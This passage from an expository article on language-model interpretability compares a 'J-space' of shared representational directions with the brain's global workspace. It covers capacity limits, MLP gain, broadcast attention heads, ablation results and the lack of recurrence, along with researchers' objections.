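v(animal) = 0.6 × a + 0.8 × (its own part)

If the residual stream contains 5 × a, its dot product with every animal's direction is 3. Its dot product with a colour's direction is 0 if the two categories have nothing in common. Increasing the amount of a therefore raises the scores of all 80 animals at once. They can't all fit into the top 25 at one layer, but the researchers counted a word if it appeared there at any of the workspace layers. The workspace includes 14 of the 25 sampled layers, so up to 350 words could be counted.

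The same example explains why a new category clears the old one. If the model replaces *a* with a direction shared by colours, all the animals lose their high scores together. When Gurnee and colleagues followed eight animals with eight colours, colour words dominated the readings after one colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Within a block, however, individual words remained present long after the model had read them, so they were cleared by the new topic rather than by the passage of time.

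Six is the number of unrelated words that showed up while the model was reading. It isn't a memory span like the ones psychologists measure, because nobody asked the model to remember the list and every word stayed in its cache, where attention could still find it (though the N-back errors show that such retrieval can go wrong). Six could also be too low an estimate of what the workspace holds, because a count of active J-lens directions misses concepts without a single-token name, as Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues.

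A person's workspace also limits how well they can do two things at once, and Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing for this. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could represent two concepts at the same token position when told to, but had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem in the J-space while also representing another concept. Dehaene and Naccache call the drop in performance moderate and say it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

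### Broadcasting through layers and positions

Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to several different questions, which suggests that many processes read from the J-space. To find out whether the model's weights favour this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly MLPs respond to J-lens directions. They fed a direction v from one layer into the MLP of the layer immediately after it and compared the size of its output with the typical output for random directions:

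gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / median of |MLP(random direction)|

The gain of J-lens directions was close to 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them and fell again near the output. The comparison directions, along which individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream, had a gain of about 1 throughout.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. The features most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, and the least aligned half had a gain close to 1. In the early workspace layers, the most closely aligned features had an even higher gain than the J-lens directions. They take this as a sign that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

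We should partly expect high gain, because researchers choose J-lens directions for their effect on the output, and much of that effect passes through MLPs. Butlin and his co-authors make a similar point about broadcasting in general, that J-lens directions may be unusually influential just because the method selects influential directions. Gain also measures the size of a response, not how many components respond, although a separate analysis of the weights found that directions aligned with the J-space connect to more neurons as well as more strongly. The test also presents each direction to the MLP on its own, while a real residual stream contains many other things that could change the response.

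The researchers also looked for attention heads that specialise in carrying J-space content between positions. They scored each head on its gain, calculated from the matrices that determine what it copies, and on whether it copies a word's direction faithfully. If a head receives "spider", its output should be closer to the direction for "spider" than to the directions for other words. They judged each head by the worse of its two rankings and called the top 1 per cent in the workspace layers "broadcast heads".

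These heads stood out clearly from heads chosen in the same way for other sets of directions. One comparison set was the J-lens directions after a random rotation, which leaves the angles between them unchanged. The heads chosen for the rotated set scored much lower on both measures, so the result depends on where the directions point rather than on the angles between them.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the broadcast heads' output and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers:

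| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | Slightly higher than before |
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

To report an injected concept, the model has to carry it from the user's message to a later point in its reply, so removing the heads should impair these reports if the heads relay J-space content. Ordinary prediction was largely unaffected, so the heads are unlikely to be important for everything. However, the random heads were a fairly weak control, because the researchers matched them for number and layer but not for how strongly they copy information. A stricter test would remove heads that copy information equally strongly but carry other content.

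Butlin and his co-authors consider this the right kind of evidence but find it inconclusive. The scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. The size of a head supports their concern, because everything it copies has to pass through a value vector of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers, while J-lens directions in the workspace layers spread over most of the residual stream. The broadcast heads were concentrated in the first half of the workspace layers, where the directions are less spread out and one head can carry a larger share of them.

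### Shared neurons and missing loops

Dehaene and Naccache's remaining objections concern the physical structure of the workspace. Their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, but the J-space uses the same units that carry all the model's other content. They think the physical constraints of brains probably favoured specialised cells, although recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint that brains may also use overlapping patterns. They regard such details as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say the J-space has many of the functional properties of the brain's workspace but only some of its architectural ones.

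The lack of recurrence is a more serious difference. In the brain, signals travel back and forth between areas, which keeps information active and lets later stages influence earlier ones. Within a single pass through a transformer, signals move only from earlier layers to later ones. Dehaene and Naccache add that a transformer has no activity of its own between inputs, so it can't reproduce the activity patterns of a resting brain.

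Gurnee and colleagues reply that depth can partly replace recurrence. A recurrent network that runs for ten steps applies the same weights ten times. A ten-layer network could use those weights in every layer or use different weights in each, so it can do at least as much in ten steps. To continue beyond its last layer, a transformer has to write tokens and read them back, which passes on far less information than the brain's loops do. Dehaene and Naccache accept both depth and writing text as partial substitutes for recurrence. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining difference affects any of the theory's functional predictions.

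Recurrence also keeps contents in the brain's workspace over time. A transformer needs this less because attention can retrieve earlier results from the cache. The J-space can therefore change abruptly from one token to the next without the model losing access to what was there before.

One proposed experiment tests whether the J-space nevertheless helps to bridge gaps. People seem to need awareness of the connection between two stimuli to learn it when a pause separates them, but not when they overlap. The version for language models uses sequences whose first word determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space impairs the model's completions when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent. If this result is confirmed, it will connect the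 J-space with a central feature of working memory. But longer gaps may also make the task harder in general, in which case any damage to the model might impair completions across those gaps first.

### Circuit, module or shared format

Attention heads and MLPs do the computing, and they use the J-space's directions to pass on results. The directions themselves don't compute anything, so the J-space isn't a circuit. The broadcast heads are closer to being part of a circuit because they have an identifiable function, but they use the J-space and aren't part of it.

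"Functional module" fits better, because the 14-task ablation harmed performance on some tasks much more than on others. But that was only a single dissociation, and the J-space would be an unusual module, since the ablation deleted different directions at different positions.

In global workspace theory, however, modules are the specialised processors that the workspace connects. They are encapsulated, meaning that each works largely without access to what the others are doing. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of such modules. Han and colleagues found neurons specialised for language and for different kinds of reasoning, but specialised neurons aren't necessarily encapsulated. Every MLP reads the whole residual stream, including what other parts of the network have written there.

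Without separate modules, it is less clear what global broadcasting means. In the theory, it means that every module receives the contents of the workspace. In a language model, we can only say that J-lens directions influence a large number of later components. Butlin and his co-authors, in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, therefore separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

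| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning |
| Privileged stream | These representations also form a unified whole, for instance because shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has |
| Workspace as in the theory | The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them |

They find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for a single stream. The lens could detect representations for both arithmetic and creative writing even if the two used separate mechanisms and had little influence on each other, because both affect later words. However, one category can clear another, and each step of a sum influences the next, which suggests more unity than that. Nobody has yet found what determines which representations enter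 the J-space, so it isn't known whether one mechanism does this or many.

The J-space is perhaps best described as a shared format, like the fixed interface in Nanda's comparison with software. A shared format can exist without its own neurons or encapsulated modules.
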